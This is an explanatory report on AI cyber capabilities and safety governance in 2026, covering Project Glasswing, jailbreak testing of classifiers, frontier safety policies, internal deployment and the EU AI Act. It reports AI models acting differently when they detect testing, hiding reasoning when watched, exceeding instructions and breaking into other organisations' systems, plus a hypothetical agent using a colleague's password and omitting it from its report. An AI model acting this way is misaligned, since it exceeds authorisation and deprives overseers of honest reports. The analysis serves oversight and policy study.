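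On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these abilities came from the model's general strength in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public and said it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, so the company had the capability before it had the protection a public release would need.

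Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had patched both flaws before Anthropic described them. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from the details, so that people could later check that it had not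 changed its account.

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of them in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found with Anthropic's previous best model in an earlier version.

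*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

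### How many flaws were patched

Anthropic separately used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of these flaws, and Openwall (2026), a software security site, recorded the figures from the day the count first appeared.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
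| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports went out without independent review and may include false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and these figures do not measure installation.

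Most of the delay comes from human work. Outside security firms reproduce a flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and then the maintainers design a fix. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the number of reports was a bigger problem than the time each one needed. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. For these companies, staff who could act on the results mattered more than having the most capable model.

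Security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Outsiders can use the hashes to check individual findings later, but not to check whether the totals are right.

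Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found problems with those totals. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In September, Anthropic's summary reported 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's own May figures show a similar gap. Reviewers examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed about 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as serious ones. So the model found many genuine flaws, but its severity ratings were too high.

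Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the early discovery gave the maintainers no advantage.

### The public release of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to release a model of this class. A week later it released one, Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. It said the model's safeguards were now robust enough for general use, and it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. But Anthropic did not state in the announcement what failure rate it considered acceptable, so readers can't tell what test the safeguards had passed since 2 June.

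The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, including most questions about biology and chemistry. They intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

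Before the launch, testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before they were widely used.

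The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions. The defenders therefore kept an advantage after the public release, as long as the classifiers kept working.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended the models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

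Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could produce the same results, as it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained another classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government and the company had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting one only after the suspension. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to discover. If this scale had existed before 9 June, the two sides could have argued about the jailbreak's score. Instead, the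 government relied on export controls, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although the order did not affect Mythos Preview.

### How long the head start lasted

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Defenders' head start in cybersecurity lasted longer than that, because Fable 5's classifiers kept the public from using most of its cybersecurity abilities. The head start would end when attackers could get an equally skilled model without working safeguards, most obviously an open-weight model.

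AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. On a broader measure of ability, it found an average gap of only four months since January 2026.

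If the gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. This projection is based on averages, so an unusually large advance could take longer to match. A test score also does not show when a particular criminal could afford to run the model. Anthropic gave a wider range in June, when it forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

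By early November, at the end of the projected window, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Large companies such as Mozilla had used the time well, but six months was too short for volunteer maintainers. Faster repairs may be a better remedy than a longer wait, since they helped defenders more in Daniel Commey's model of withholding.

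The most capable closed models have kept improving in the meantime. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that AISI uses for tests. On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

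If the gap holds, people will be able to download a model with similar skills by about the middle of 2027. Each advance therefore begins a new head start before defenders have finished with the last one, unless developers slow down. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would do so for at least six weeks.

Defenders who always have the newest model keep some advantage. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks a leading model could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six months behind could complete tasks less than half as long. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and an older model may be good enough to find it.

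### Using the delay to prepare

Withholding a model can give defenders a fairly predictable period to prepare, although it cannot keep the ability out of circulation for long if others reach it within months. A firm that supplies software to hospitals can search its code for flaws today with a model about as good as the one attackers may have in half a year. The argument for withholding weakens as others catch up faster, and The Decoder notes AISI's warning that defenders now have less time. It also depends on the kind of danger, since six months can be enough to patch a browser but is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

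Two years before Glasswing, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a way to organise this preparation. Their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), adapts the procedure for reporting software flaws to the abilities of AI models. Developers or independent researchers who discover a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. Before the ability became public, the coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond.

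In one scenario, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with the developer to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it helps people design pathogens. No maintainer can patch this problem, so governments would follow the technology's progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

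O'Brien and colleagues accept that the proposal depends on clear definitions and agency responsibilities that did not yet exist. Many of the experts they interviewed said that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might therefore report too much and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might stay silent because they could not tell whether the law protected them. It was also unclear which agency should respond to some dangers, such as a model that deceives its operators. The trouble open-source maintainers have had with Anthropic's reports suggests a serious risk that reports will overwhelm the coordinator even when most are accurate.

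Glasswing put part of this idea into practice, but with the developer as the coordinator. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is narrower than the 2024 proposal, because the government can't learn what other abilities a new model has from reports of software flaws.

The same delay could guide decisions about open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach rather than a simple choice between open and closed models. A developer would open a model further only when it had credible evidence that the risks were under control. The paper also proposes public spending on preparedness, so that a model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once society was better protected.

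Özcan and colleagues see benefits in openness, including cheaper research and wider access to powerful tools, and they want restrictions to depend on a model's abilities. The ten most downloaded text-generating models on one large repository differed in size by a factor of about 400, so a single rule for all of them would make little sense. Özcan and colleagues also point out that users sometimes weaken an open model's safeguards by accident when they train it further.

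The main obstacle, which they identify themselves, is that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A tiered system delays wide access to an ability only if most of the developers whose models have it take part. The leading open-weight models come from several Chinese companies, so American and European developers could not maintain that delay on their own.

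### Who gets early access

A company that releases a model to defenders first has to decide who counts as a defender. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI vets the people who can use its less restricted models for security work. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them compete with other vendors as well as defend against attackers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but no such body chose Glasswing's partners.

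The US government also has power over access. When it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in late June, a group of American organisations got the model back first and foreign partners had to wait. A hospital or power company outside the United States may reasonably hesitate to rely on the model for defence if US officials can cut off its access.

Small defenders are at a disadvantage even when nobody means to exclude them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best available security tools, when about 200 had access to Mythos Preview. Choosing partners whose software reaches the most people is a sensible way to use a scarce tool. Even without access to the model, a small clinic benefits when a large supplier fixes software the clinic uses. But the clinic gains nothing if it installs updates late or depends on an obscure program that no partner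 maintains.

Fable 5 did not fill this gap, because its classifiers send security questions to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the classifiers would divert some legitimate security work. In August the company created a $35 million fund of free usage for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. An application process is fairer than private lobbying, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings still needs time to apply and then to deal with what the model finds.

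More access would also produce more reports, and repairs are already the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites three security organisations that expect attackers using AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. A shorter limit makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but it is harder to justify when the maintainer is a volunteer with a long queue of reports, who may not have time to reach a flaw before it is published.

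### Weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, the same problem arose in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

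In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, which outsiders cannot check while the details remain secret.

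Secrecy is more useful for a weakness in a widely used encryption method than for an ordinary software flaw. No single group of maintainers can repair the weakness, so everyone who relies on the method has to move to another, which can take years. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Closed models have only a short lead over open ones, which supports her argument. If other researchers can find the same weaknesses within months, a pause at two American companies would delay the people designing replacements without stopping an adversary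 for long. Her argument still allows withholding the details of an attack while people replace the method it breaks. It is less persuasive for a discovery that only an unreleased model could make, but a company would struggle to tell whether a discovery was of that kind.

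## Do AI companies' advance safety conditions hold when the capability arrives?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it found the model could do. Many AI companies have also promised in advance how they would respond if a future model turned out to be dangerous. They publish these promises in frontier safety policies, which cover the most capable ("frontier") models of the day. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

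### How a frontier safety policy works

Most policies start with capability thresholds. In 2025 one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. OpenAI's equivalent, called "High", was the ability to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. These fixed comparisons are important because if a company compared each new model only with those already on sale, a series of small advances could pass every test and still add up to a dangerous ability.

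The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices and measured how well it could do some of the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a less thorough test may miss a dangerous ability. Seven of the twelve policies include this aim.

A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, usually against both theft of its weights and misuse by its users, and the developer promises not to proceed without them. METR found conditions for halting release in nine policies and for halting development in eight. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the higher Critical threshold, for abilities that could create an unprecedented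 kind of threat, also needs safeguards during development.

Khlaaf and West say that capability thresholds are not safety requirements, but a promise that falls short of a safety requirement can still change what a company does.

### Claude Opus 4 and the next level

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections than any of its earlier models had needed. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This part of the policy worked as intended, because Anthropic had described the ability in advance, tested for it and strengthened its protections without waiting for someone to misuse the model.

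But Anthropic had dropped another promise. In 2023 it wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4. The policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 had the thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main list of revisions did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

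The original promise would have kept Anthropic's requirements one level ahead of its models. Without such a rule, a company may have to decide what protection a dangerous ability needs when it already has a model with that ability and wants to release it.

### How the companies revised their policies

All three of the leading American developers have changed their policies since 2023, in different directions.

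| Revision | Earlier position | Later position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Define the next safety level, including warning-sign tests, before training a model at the current one | Thresholds for the next level, without the detailed tests | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Release High-capability models once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Somewhat looser |
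| OpenAI, April 2025 | Test for dangerous powers of persuasion | Rely on terms of service and monitoring after release | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Less specific definitions of critical abilities | Sharper definitions, and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Mostly tighter |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Halt new models if they outpace safety measures | A weaker promise to halt | Looser |
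| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical levels only | Additional "tracked" levels in some fields | Tighter |

The change to OpenAI's release limit was smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new thresholds describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. A model with a High capability and excellent safeguards might have qualified for release under either rule.

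OpenAI's decision on persuasion was a clearer change, because it moved the main protection from before release to afterwards. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument unconvincing, since OpenAI's earlier threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy does cover harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) also said in the announcement that it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

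According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the company's best-known promise, which was to halt work on new models if its safety measures could not keep up. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought the earlier promises had improved safety, even though Anthropic could change them, because the company had treated breaking them as a serious matter. But he preferred that Anthropic retreat openly rather than maintain a promise it no longer meant to keep.

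Holden Karnofsky had defended frequent revision before most of these changes. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he compared the policies to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to find its faults. He thought thorough research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should try imperfect rules now and improve them. He advised critics to judge companies less by the rigor of their first policies than by how often they revised them and whether they resolved open questions.

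This is the argument for iterative deployment, applied to the rules instead of the models. It is a good reason to forgive a vague first draft. But a company can revise a rule either to make it more accurate or to avoid obeying it, so whether the new rule gives at least as much protection as the old one is a better measure of progress than the number of revisions. Google DeepMind's extra levels probably meet that standard, but Anthropic's changes do not, because nothing equally specific replaced the missing warning-sign tests.

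### Clauses about rivals

Fortune reported that under OpenAI's 2025 revision, the company would also consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any change it made to its requirements for this reason.

Such a clause is reasonable because a company protects few people by holding back an AI model if attackers can already use a similar one, as in Daniel Commey's model of withholding.

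The case is much weaker for accidents. A rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to disobey its operators, and a second unreliable model adds to the danger. If several companies have such a clause, a single release by the least careful developer could also lead them all to relax their rules, even though each would have preferred that nobody did.

Anthropic has made a promise with the opposite condition, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says Anthropic will never have to keep this promise because at least one rival will always refuse.

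### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. This was the first real test of Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

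The framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted after the 2025 revision that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI had set the threshold before the capability arrived, but left the safeguards to be defined afterwards.

OpenAI then isolated its testing environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and added monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new, stricter standard. Monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

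By 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching the thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

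According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI released Astra even after its testers said they could not determine whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, which weakened the other main way of checking a model, reading its reasoning.

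The Critical threshold therefore led to expensive precautions but did not settle whether OpenAI could release the model. Engineers who define safety requirements first, as is usual, treat an inconclusive test as a failure because the developer has to show that the product meets them. OpenAI had promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which left the company to decide what an inconclusive test meant.

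### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two criteria, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The criteria were whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and what its user had authorised, and how it reported its work to the user.

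Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose an AI agent updating a company's records lacks permission to open one file. A lazy agent might abandon the whole job, while an overly persistent one might open the file with a colleague's password. If the persistent agent then reports only that it has updated the records, its user may never learn that it used the password.

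Neither criterion was a capability threshold. The 2025 framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but OpenAI held this model back because of its behaviour. The decision fits OpenAI's promise 16 months earlier, after the flattering GPT-4o update, to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

Outsiders could not judge how strict the standard was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision, but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the criteria meant and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how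 likely this model was to cause harm.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These circumstances make it hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without them, though they do not show that the safety concerns were a pretext.

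Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, so the standard delayed a product by weeks. Without a published pass mark, the public cannot tell how much of the difference between the two decisions came from a better model and how much from OpenAI's judgement.

### Is public release too late a checkpoint?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A check just before public release cannot prevent harm that happens during testing.

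METR had argued earlier that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Spies or criminals might steal its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR therefore considers the usual comparison with consumer products misleading. A car mainly endangers people once it is on the road, so a crash test before sale comes early enough. METR instead compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

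Some of these risks begin when a company trains a model. The company can stop using the model immediately, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training it, securing its weights, and testing for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It still considers testing before public release necessary.

A company's internal use of AI matters most if it speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic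 had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Others could not fully check this reading because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes), by a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that delaying only public release could make things worse if the most serious danger arises inside a company. Employees use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which helps them build the next. If the first model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people's interests, it can pass that on to its successors. By the time the company considers releasing one of them, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models, so governments, outside researchers and voters underestimate what the company has. A small group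 also gains abilities that nobody else can use.

The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It argues that giving a model only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefit of releasing it. It also suggests that a company should publicly release a model able to automate AI research before using it for that research.

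The essay also sets out the main objections. Public release gives criminals access to the model, and rivals can use it to speed up their own research. Delaying release might also be a first step towards slowing development. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but doubts that it does so over several years, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

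This advice fits AI that automates research better than AI that finds software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and an immediate public release would have let attackers use it to look for the same ones. Even so, a company that cites safety when it withholds a model should say what its own staff use it for. Some partial measures, such as letting outside evaluators use internal models, would reduce secrecy without giving criminals access.

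### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restrictions that apply before public release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legislation. He wrote there that the industry needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

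Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

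The company also paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that the classifiers meant to stop misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable, but safety and security research is exempt from the wait.

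Pausing general releases widens the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models if the company keeps improving its internal ones. Delaying training and limiting internal use hold back the company's own lead, an approach closer to what the AI Futures essay recommends.

The 14-day wait is probably too short to have much effect by itself. If a new model made research 20 per cent faster than the old one, the company would lose about three days' work by using the old model for another 14 days. The wait could be more useful if testers found a serious fault during those two weeks, before the model had influenced its successor.

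The training delay may not gain much time either, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and other companies have not agreed to wait. But even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon, the delay could reduce risk if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date and it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Despite the delay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

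Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but writes that the access has fallen short of it, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also questions Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, because Amodei does not explain how the company would find out.

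### Promises and competition

The best evidence that advance conditions change decisions comes from Claude Opus 4 and Astra. In both cases the company first named a dangerous ability, then found signs of it in tests and took precautions its policy required. Anthropic might have added filters to Claude Opus 4 anyway, but OpenAI is less likely to have delayed its largest training run without a strong reason.

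But the threshold was only one of OpenAI's reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and an incident in which other models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's pauses that summer were more clearly a response to events. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after three incidents, Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. Fortune (2026) adds that some people in the industry credited an open letter from AI company employees. It quotes a commentator known as Roon, who hoped that next time companies would slow down before an incident.

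Competition has most clearly affected the wording of the policies, in OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's weaker promise to halt. Its effect on individual releases is harder to see because companies announce the models they hold back but have little reason to publicise that a decision to release was close.

Most of the known delays lasted weeks. Anthropic probably gave up the most, by keeping Mythos from the public from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying later that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with a lead can accept such a loss more easily than one trying to catch up. No company is known to have kept an advance condition when doing so meant falling far behind its rivals, so nobody knows whether one would.

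Many of the people who would have to keep these conditions doubt that they will hold. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing all the leading developers together, rather than asking their employers for stronger promises.

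## What do governments require before release, and what if the standards are not ready?

A government can impose the same rule on every developer in its territory, so none of them falls behind a local rival by obeying it. The rule may set requirements that developers must meet before release, or it may only make them report what they do. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required companies to get official approval before releasing a new general-purpose AI model. The EU had written binding conditions for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards were late.

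### The EU's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its most detailed conditions apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is close to an operational design domain. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as lifts, and software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money.

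Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and ensure that a person can oversee it. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most of the listed uses themselves. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessor called a notified body unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. A provider that later makes a substantial, unplanned change to the system must repeat the assessment.

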